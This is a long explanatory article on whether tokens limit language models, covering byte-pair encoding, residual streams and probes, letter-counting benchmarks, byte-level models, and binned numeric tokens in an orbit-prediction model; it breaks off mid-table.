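# Do Tokens Limit What Language Models Represent? World Models, Continuous Reasoning and Control Through Activations

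## How text becomes tokens and tokens become activations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes a single byte, and each token has an integer that stands for it. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers fix the vocabulary, the finite set of all the model's tokens, before training begins. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and 196,608 for Solar Open.

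A language model takes in tokens and produces tokens, but the computation in between uses vectors, which are lists of numbers that can take any value (up to rounding). This matters because much of what text describes varies smoothly, such as temperature, distance and the position of a cup on a table, and a system confined to tokens might model it only crudely. Whether tokens limit what a language model represents therefore depends on what is lost at the input and output, and on how often the computation has to pass through them.

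### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. The usual way to build one is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which at the time typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any others.

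The procedure first splits each word into characters and adds an end-of-word mark, written here as "·". It then counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. The paper's demonstration code uses four words with made-up frequencies: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs are equally frequent, and the code happens to merge "e s" first. The first five merges are as follows.

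| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The vocabulary now holds the eleven original symbols and five new ones. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the same order. It splits "lowest", which never occurred in the data, into "low" and "est·".

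These splits come from counting, even when they look like grammar, and on real text they are often odd. OpenAI's tokenizer guide, *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, shows "antidisestablishmentarianism" under several vocabularies. GPT-3's vocabulary keeps "establishment" whole, while GPT-4o's cuts it into "est" and "ablishment". Modern tokenizers also start from bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text, though not with equal efficiency. A Japanese birthday greeting of nine characters takes 14 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary and 8 in GPT-4o's.

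GPT-4o mini's tokenizer splits the guide's test sentence, "tiktoken is great!", into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Spaces usually go with the word that follows. The model receives the tokens as the list 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. Without the exclamation mark, it would have five integers from which to predict the sixth.

### Between the two ends

The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The integer 2212 selects row 2212, which is the embedding of " great". The integer is used only to select the row, so it doesn't matter that 2212 is larger than 382. The model also needs information about word order, because attention by itself doesn't account for it.

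There are now five vectors, one per position, and each changes as it passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this changing vector the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

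A layer makes two additions to the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified and without the rescaling steps, the vector at position $i$ goes through layer $l$ like this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W^{h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \sum_{u} n_u\, w_u$$

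The upper line describes attention. Each attention head $h$ compares the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at all positions up to and including $i$, and converts the similarities into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then multiplies the weighted average of those vectors by a learned matrix $W^{h}$ and adds the result to the stream. In the example, a head at " great" might put most of its weight on "oken", where earlier layers could already have encoded that "t", "ikt" and "oken" together form the name of some software.

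The head reads the activation at the earlier position, $x_j^{l-1}$, rather than the integer 2488. This activation includes everything that the layers below have worked out. Later positions therefore have access to the vectors the model computed at earlier ones, so the text is not the model's only memory of what came before.

The lower line contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a fixed non-linear function to it, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is a single number, $n_u$, called the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector $w_u$ by this number and adds the product to the stream. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

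After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at " great" by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only possible next tokens were "!", "." and " for", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it picks "!", which is the integer 0 in this vocabulary, row 0 of the embedding matrix becomes the input at the next position, and the process repeats.

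The discrete steps are the token lookup at the input and the sampling of a token at the output. Everything between them is continuous, including the probabilities. Sampling discards much of the information in the final vector. If "!" and "." were almost equally likely, the sampled token doesn't show that, nor does it preserve anything in the vector that had no effect on the choice.

### Directions, features and probes

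To find out what the vectors in the middle hold, researchers need a way to read them. Two dimensions are enough to show how. Suppose that a model has just two neurons in some layer, and that four sentences produce these (invented) activations:

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is good | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The food was good | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| The food is bad | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
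| The food was bad | 3 | 5 | −2 | 8 |

The difference between the two neurons' values separates praise from complaint, and their sum separates present from past. Neither neuron alone separates praise from complaint. Neuron 1, for example, has the value 3 for both "is good" and "was bad". Sentiment and tense are features here, meaning properties of the input that the activations encode. Sentiment varies along the direction (1, −1) and tense along (1, 1).

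A probe is a small model trained on labelled examples to detect such a property. A linear probe for sentiment trained on this table could learn the weights 1 and −1. It would then classify a new sentence at (4, 1) as positive because 4 − 1 is above zero. Real probes do the same in thousands of dimensions. The hypothesis that features in general correspond to directions has considerable support but no proof. Ferrando and colleagues also describe evidence that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which would help explain why most individual neurons respond to apparently unrelated things.

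It is easy to read too much into a probe's high accuracy. The probe above may have detected sentiment or just the word "good", and we can't tell which from four sentences. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same problem for grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the specific word instead. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task from its labels, whatever the model encodes, so careful experimenters retrain it on scrambled labels as a check. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, uses a stricter standard. It counts an activation as encoding the answer only if a linear readout recovers the answer, the same readout flips when the causal direction in the question flips, and control directions do no better than chance.

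Directions also allow experiments. Subtracting each activation's component along (1, −1) moves the four points to (2, 2), (4, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 4), which removes sentiment but keeps tense. If the model's output stays the same, the output did not depend on sentiment as the probe found it. Adding to the component instead of deleting it is a form of steering, which a later section covers.

### Four places where tokens could impose a limit

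Tokens may limit a model at its input. A token's embedding has no parts that correspond to letters, which is the usual explanation for why models miscount them. Testing for such limits means comparing models with different tokenizers. Loss per token isn't comparable between them, because they cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers usually divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes to get bits per byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) applies this score to untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same, but on English web text the score was best for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The paper also examines a 24-layer network that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between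 bits per byte and task scores was −0.30 at its strongest, on a set of maths problems. A better bits-per-byte score is therefore weak evidence that a tokenizer gives a more capable model.

Continuous quantities are encoded with the same vocabulary. A thermometer reading becomes a few digit tokens whose integer IDs don't indicate size, so a model has to learn in training that 2.9 is close to 3.0. The same digit can even have different IDs. In GPT-3's vocabulary, the first 2 in "2 + 2 = 4" is token 17, and the second, which follows a space, is token 362. GPT-4o's vocabulary uses 17 for both.

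Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each next token in a huge body of text. If the text continues with "!" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.67, the penalty is −log₂ 0.67, or about 0.6 bits. If the text had continued with ".", the penalty would have been 2 bits. The penalty does not refer directly to the situation the text describes, so a world model, an internal representation of a system's state and how it changes, can arise only because it helps predict tokens. A separate section covers the mathematics of how far training on prediction encourages world models.

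The least obvious place where tokens limit a model is between reasoning steps. As the formula for attention shows, a head in layer $l$ reads the output of layer $l-1$ at earlier positions. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so whatever layer 60 adds at one position can reach later positions only from layer 61 upward, where 36 layers of computation remain. No attention head reads the vector that leaves layer 96. That vector can influence what follows only through the token drawn from it, and one token out of 200,019 carries at most 17.6 bits. A chain of dependent steps too long to fit within one pass through the layers must therefore pass information through tokens repeatedly. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, works this way, while continuous thought avoids the limit by feeding back a vector in place of the token.

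### Representable, learned, used

People who argue that tokens limit a model may mean that the model cannot represent something, that training does not lead it to represent it, or that the model represents it but does not use the representation. These claims need different evidence, and the problems they describe need different remedies, which do not always include changing the vocabulary.

Parity, the task of reporting whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, illustrates the difference between the first two. Drawing on earlier work, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that some settings of a transformer's weights compute parity, but that training fails to find them in practice. Coarse tokens can't explain this failure, because each bit is its own symbol. The paper explains it by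 sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer. In parity, every flip changes it. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many long strings on which no single flip changes the answer. The weights for functions without enough such strings, such as parity, occupy zero volume in weight space, so random initialization misses them. Majority, the task of reporting whether 1s outnumber 0s, has plenty of such strings, and transformers learned it reliably in the experiments.

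The proof covers the starting weights. The evidence that the bias toward insensitive functions persists after training is partly empirical. "Unlearnable" also has a strict meaning here, because one set of weights must work at every length. By that standard, the theorem also rules out learning to report the first bit of the string, which is an easy task.

Claims about what a transformer "can represent" need the same care. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that a well-known set of weights for computing parity relied on position codes that depend on the total length of the input, which most positions in a left-to-right model cannot access. Kövér and colleagues prove a broader limit for the transformers they study. If the small constant that prevents division by zero in the rescaling step stays above zero, none of these transformers can compute any non-constant yes-or-no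 function with a fixed margin of confidence on inputs of unlimited length. Because the proof concerns unlimited length, it shows little about real models, which do useful work on texts of ordinary length.

Comparing probes with a model's answers gives evidence that the model can represent something and fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate. In one setting, a probe on the last layer still found the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) proposes an explanation for a similar gap early in training, in the open model Pythia-6.9B. After 512 training steps, a probe could tell from the activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's output did not yet reflect this. To choose between two verb forms, the output layer can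 use only one direction, the difference between the two forms' vectors in the final matrix. If the activations for singular and plural subjects separate along some other direction, the output layer can't use that information to choose the verb. Similarly, in the food sentences, an output layer that read only the sum of the two neurons would give "is good" and "is bad" the same score.

A model can also answer correctly without depending on what a probe finds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets such as "([{}])". A probe could estimate from the residual stream how many brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting what the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from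 a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. However, further interventions inside the attention computation suggested that the decoded directions do help to steer that link, so whether a feature counts as used depends partly on where the experimenter intervenes. The models had only two layers, with one attention head per layer, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds at the scale of a commercial system.

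## Letters inside tokens

Language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's, and the usual explanation is that they receive tokens instead of individual letters. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", though the split depends on the surrounding text. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) list variants such as "Strawberry", "STRAWBERRY" and "(strawberry", which GPT-4's tokenizer covers with 22 different tokens. A model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

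### Counting from a table

Hidden letters don't make counting impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the tokens of a string and $\#_a(z)$ the number of times the letter $a$ occurs in $z$. Then

$$\#_a(z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#_a(z_i)$$

because every occurrence of the letter lies inside exactly one token. (This holds for plain English letters, which take up one byte each. A tokenizer that works on bytes can cut an accented letter in half.) If the tokens are "straw" and "berry", the counts are 1 and 2, and the total is 3. Since the vocabulary is finite, all the counts fit in a table. For 200,019 tokens and 26 letters it has about 5.2 million entries, most of them zero. A model would need this table in its weights and a way to add up the entries. An attention head can do most of the adding: with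 equal weight on both tokens it outputs the average, 1.5, which a later layer has to scale by the number of tokens.

Finding a letter's position takes more information, namely the length of every token and the places of each letter within it. If the first token that contains the letter is $z_k$, the letter's first position, counting from zero, is

$$\text{pos}_a = \sum_{i<k} \text{len}(z_i) + \text{offset}_a(z_k)$$

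For the last occurrence, $z_k$ is the last token that contains the letter. The last r in "strawberry" has offset 3 in "berry", and "straw" has length 5, so the answer is 8. This table is also finite, but there are more ways to make a mistake. Counting treats all tokens alike and ignores their order. To locate a letter, the model has to pick out one token, ignore the tokens after it, and add the letter's offset in that token to the lengths of the tokens before it. Counting the distinct letters in a word also takes more than a sum over tokens, because a letter that occurs in two tokens counts only once.

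Boman reports no experiments. Whether models learn such a table, and whether they use it, are empirical questions.

### CharBench

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, put them to a large-scale test. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a text corpus, balanced by length, and built four tasks from them:

- count how often a letter occurs ("s" in "mississippi": 4)
- count the distinct letters ("balloon": 5)
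- find a letter's first position ("e" in "cheese": 2)
- find a letter's last position ("n" in "cinnamon": 7)

The prompt told the models to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
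| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79 | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81 | 45 | 54 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 43 | 34 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Average | 77 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the order of the tasks is still informative because it matches the amount of work each one requires. The 77% for counting probably overstates the models' ability. Most letters in a short word occur in it only once, so a model that always answered "one" would do well. Accuracy fell as the true count rose, with a correlation of −0.31 on average and −0.53 for Mistral 7B, which did far better at counting a letter than at any other task.

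The number of tokens in a word had little bearing on whether the models answered correctly, which suggests that splitting words into tokens was not what confused them. The average correlation between the number of tokens and a correct answer was −0.05 for counting a letter, 0.00 for finding its first position and −0.04 for finding its last. Word length mattered more, at −0.21 for counting a letter and −0.38 for counting distinct letters. For the position tasks, the length of the token containing the queried letter also mattered. In GPT-4o, the best model, it was the strongest predictor tested, with correlations of about −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last.

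So the evidence favours a narrower complaint, that long tokens obscure where a letter is, but not strongly. The correlations are all modest, and long tokens occur only in long words, which are harder anyway. Strings of at most ten characters also vary little in their number of tokens, which limits how strong any correlation with token count could be. Uzan and Pinter also found that most models failed on the same last-position questions but on different counting questions. However, models that get two thirds of their answers wrong will share many errors by chance, so the shared failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

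### Newer models

Small open models now do well on simple character tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Its closest task to letter counting is finding the length of a string. With four worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8% at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Several models were almost always right about whether a string contains a given letter.

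Models still struggle to find character positions in longer texts. In one task, a model gets a document of 200 to 500 words and has to return the text between two character positions. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, got 6.75% right. This may be because the model has to add up the lengths of hundreds of tokens, and one wrong length makes the total wrong. If it got each length right 99% of the time, independently, it would get 300 in a row right only about 5% of the time.

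Larni and colleagues blame tokenization more than Uzan and Pinter do. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers split into shorter pieces (1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English). Accuracy differed significantly in only 25 of 197 comparisons, but models did better on the random strings in 23 of those. The shorter tokens might explain this advantage, while the strings' unfamiliarity can't. They also report that, without reasoning, models' accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. This is weaker evidence, because words with that many tokens are also longer.

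Larger models can work around the problem. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests GPT-5 and other models from 2025 on practical tasks that depend on single characters, such as reading a board game drawn in text. One task is to list every difference between two pictures made of characters. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, GPT-4 scored 0.04 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. GPT-5 used 6,624 tokens per answer, compared with 79 for GPT-4.

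Reasoning models spend many of those tokens writing out the input character by character. Each character then has its own token, which attention can read directly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, but Hou and colleagues also tested a single model, o4-mini, at different reasoning settings. Its accuracy at finding diagonal lines on the game board was 97% at the high setting and 42% at the low one. Spelling out the input isn't enough for every task. GPT-5 got only 40% of Morse and Caesar cipher texts exactly right, though its answers were close. On DNA and protein sequences, a small reasoning model did best with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse with more.

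Neither benchmark covers plain letter counting by the largest models of 2026.

### Where the spelling is

A model can write out the letters of a token only if it has learned them. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, and Amber, the weakest, spelled 59%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% for the fifth.

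The embedding matrix alone is not the table that the counting argument calls for, although it is the obvious place for this knowledge because a token's spelling never changes. Hiraoka and Inui tried to read the letters from the embeddings with linear probes, which failed, and then with small non-linear networks. In three of the models, these networks recovered the first letter with over 80% accuracy, but they did worse on each later letter, and the gap between them and the models' own spelling widened. In Amber, the networks did badly even on the first letter.

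Probes on the later layers did much better. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle of the network, and probes on the top layers identified almost every letter. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable, because a vector the model is about to use to output the letter "k" must encode "k". The rise shows roughly where the model retrieves the letter.

Models can also represent the correct letter count but give a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on letter counting, without letting them reason before answering. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so always answering "1" gave no advantage. Most of the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Yet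 linear probes at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong.

In Qwen2.5-3B, probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word, so some of the information is lost in between. Datta and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the last layers, which they say suppress the correct count. The final layer raised the probability of the model's standard answer, "1", by about 30%. "Suppress" may be too strong, because "one" is the most likely count for a letter that occurs in a word in ordinary text, and a layer that only added a preference for the most likely count would produce the same measurements.

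Language models miscount even when tokens hide nothing they need for the count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on counting the items in a bracketed list. On one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B was always right about lists of ten items but right only 5% of the time about lists of eleven, because it tends to replace odd lengths with a nearby even number. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. When the models were wrong, probes still recovered the true length 85% to 96% of the time. Much of the difficulty models have with counting the letters in "strawberry" may therefore come from counting itself.

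### Cutting the same text differently

A more direct test uses the same model and the same text but changes how the text is split into tokens. Since the vocabulary includes single letters, an experimenter can enter "strawberry" as ten single-letter tokens. The model was trained on hardly any input like this, because its tokenizer always splits a given word the same way.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the text cut into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when they cut the text at random and 90.8% when they cut it into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. To perform this well, a model must connect a sequence of letters with the word it normally receives as one or two tokens.

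All three models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to answer requests. Models without this training replied to character-level input with misspelled nonsense, though the replies were sometimes on topic. Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model treat the unusual token splits as spelling mistakes, and that a model trained only to continue text imitates them.

Splitting text into single characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's letter-counting accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. The model also got better at inventing phrases to fit an acronym (49.7% to 57.4%) and at describing what a piece of code does (68.6% to 82.9%). But with every letter visible, it still miscounted more than a quarter of the time, so letters hidden inside tokens accounted for only about a fifth of its original errors. That may understate their role, because splitting text in an unfamiliar way also hurts performance.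 On CUTE, an existing benchmark of character tasks such as spelling and editing words, the same change lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points.

### Putting the spelling into the embedding

Training a model with the spelling built in avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. Rabe and colleagues add the spelling to each token's embedding and leave the tokenizer alone. They give each of the 256 possible bytes its own learned vector and compute the embedding of token $t$ from its first 16 bytes, $b_1$ to $b_{16}$:

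$$e_{\text{bee}}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}\right)$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the ordinary embedding, and $\alpha$ is a constant that keeps the two parts about equal in size. $R_i$ rotates each byte's vector by an amount that depends on its place in the token. Without the rotation, "act" and "cat" would have the same sum. The model still processes one vector per token, so the change adds almost no computation.

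Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical data, with and without the spelling. In the largest pair, with about 900 million parameters, including the spelling raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could reverse a single word, and both tended to write it forwards instead. These are small models, but the result agrees with experiments on larger ones, in which access to the letters also helped but left most of the errors.

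The spelling also made the models slightly better at predicting text, a gain equivalent to about 8% of the training compute. The gain held steady from 40 million to 800 million parameters. Leaving out the rotation barely reduced it, so which letters a token contains seems to matter more for prediction than their order. Nobody has yet shown that the gain holds in models as large as commercial ones.

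### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models drop the learned vocabulary altogether. They read and write bytes, so "strawberry" is always the same ten symbols, whatever comes before it.

Byte-level models have to process longer sequences. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The byte-level model therefore needs about 4.7 times as many positions as the Gemma 2 one for the same text, and standard attention makes about 22 times as many comparisons between them. According to Rabe and colleagues, character-level transformers can match token-based ones given the same data, but they need much more computation.

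Byte-level input has benefits beyond spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues tested their models on typing errors, missing accents and similar changes in five languages. The byte-level model handled these substantially better than models with standard tokenizers, although it had trained on much less text. All 14 models struggled with LaTeX and unusual Unicode formatting.

Several designs reduce computation by grouping bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer groups them into patches of varying length. According to *SOMBRERO* (2026), a separate byte-level model helps set the boundaries, based on how uncertain it is about the next byte. After "strawb", the remaining letters are easy to predict, so they can share a patch, while the start of the next word is harder to predict and can begin a new one.

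H-Net learns where to place chunk boundaries as it trains the rest of the network. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) describes the steps. An encoder turns the bytes into vectors, and a routing module computes the probability that a new chunk starts at each position, then converts that probability to a yes or no. If chunks started at the "s" and the "b" in "strawberry", the main network would process two vectors instead of ten. A further step expands the result back to one vector per byte, and a decoder predicts the next byte. Two such stages, each shortening the sequence by a factor of three, leave one vector for every nine bytes, which is coarser than Gemma 2's tokenizer at 4.7 bytes per token.

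H-Net's main network therefore works on units longer than a letter, as a token-based model does. But the encoder computes each unit's vector from the unit's bytes, so the vector can include information about spelling without the model memorizing it for each vocabulary entry.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) avoids grouping bytes by keeping one vector per byte through the whole network, and it uses a hybrid form of attention. Bolmo, which *SOMBRERO* also describes, avoids training from scratch by converting a trained token-based model to bytes.

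Reading bytes isn't enough to make a model good at character tasks. Hou and colleagues note that models built on byte patches still struggle with them, which fits the evidence that much of the difficulty lies in counting and in using the information in the activations. The input is also still discrete, because a byte-level model reads symbols from a fixed set of 256 instead of 200,000.

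## Continuous quantities coded as tokens

A tokenizer can hide letters inside tokens without distorting them, because letters are already discrete. But position, temperature and time vary continuously, so they must be rounded before a model with a fixed vocabulary can read them.

### Cutting up a number line

Numbers in ordinary text appear as digits, but researchers who train a transformer on measurements often divide the range of possible values into intervals, called bins, and give each bin its own token. *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026) points out that this works with an unmodified transformer but reduces precision.

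Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, coded the positions of planets this way. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, and they cut this range into 7,000 bins. A coordinate $x$ falls in bin

$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{x}{50} + 1\right) \cdot \frac{7000}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A bin is about 0.014 AU wide, or 2.1 million kilometres. Coordinates of 1.00 and 1.01 AU both fall in bin 3,570, and 1.02 AU falls in bin 3,571.

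Rounding erases the difference between 1.00 and 1.01, which narrower bins would restore. Coding values as tokens also discards the information about which values are close together, and narrower bins don't restore that. Each bin's embedding starts as random numbers, so bin 3,570 is initially no more similar to bin 3,571 than to bin 12. The model has to learn that 3,570 and 3,571 are neighbours from the similar sequences in which they occur. The usual training penalty doesn't help, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct bin. The penalty is the same whether the remaining probability goes to the next bin or to one on the far side of the solar system.

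A continuous input avoids this. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) describes how this works for time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. Instead of looking up an embedding, the model computes the vector as

$$e = W s + b$$

where $s$ is the measured value (or several of them) and $W$ and $b$ are learned. If two values differ by 0.01, their vectors differ by 0.01 times $W$, so close values have close vectors before any training.

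Binned models can still do well. Chronos, a forecasting model, rescales each series and sorts its values into bins of equal width. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models* (2026), models of this kind can compete with specialized forecasters on data sets they were not trained on. Naive binning often destroys order and continuity, according to *Continuity and Ordinality Matter* (2026). The paper describes a compromise from recommender systems called AutoDis, which uses soft bins so that similar ages or prices get similar embeddings.

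### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts planetary orbits well also learns the physics behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This predicts positions very accurately but doesn't explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains them and applies far beyond orbits. For two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, it gives the force as

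$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant.

They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) One step ahead, the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet hasn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

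Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on a small set of new examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits the model's answers. Searches on five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three of the five, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$, don't contain the distance.

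The task was feasible. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model could not have worked it out from the positions. But the fine-tuning data included two true forces from every test system, and only distance varies within a system. A simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities and made its predictions by averaging the two most similar known cases. The symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those predictions for all five samples.

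All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when none fits well. The results show that no simple law describes the model's force predictions, not that the transformer stores five laws of gravity. A more general test in the same paper, which the next section covers, also found little sign of Newtonian mechanics.

Two further experiments gave similar results. When Vafa and colleagues trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the formula was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, in which the force at least falls with distance. They also gave three leading reasoning models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the true force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt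 didn't say that the numbers were forces.

### The map in the embeddings

A model can't calculate a force that depends on the distance between objects unless it represents their positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) checked whether the orbit model does. They searched the embedding matrix in its published weights for a direction along which the 7,000 bins lie in the right places. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates.

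An R² of 0.86 still leaves large errors here. The bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, so the typical error in a bin's position is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the positions encoded in the embeddings, the four quarters of the circle were in roughly the right places, but the points within each quarter were scattered.

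The model still predicted positions to within a tiny fraction of that error, so it must have represented them more precisely somewhere. Later layers may compute the position more accurately, or the embeddings may encode it along a curve, which a linear probe would read badly. Liu and colleagues accept that a non-linear map is possible in principle. Their R² therefore shows only that the embeddings lack a good linear map, and the model may still have a map in another form or layer.

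To find out when a good linear map forms, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points on sine waves, with between 64 and 1,024 bins. Let $V$ be the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. The results fit the formula

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

The left side is the share of variation in position that the embeddings miss. Doubling the number of bins multiplies this share by $2^{1.33}$, or about 2.5. To offset this increase, the training data must grow by a factor of $2^{1.33/1.15}$, or about 2.2. The table gives some values.

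| Bins | Training tokens | 1 − R² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
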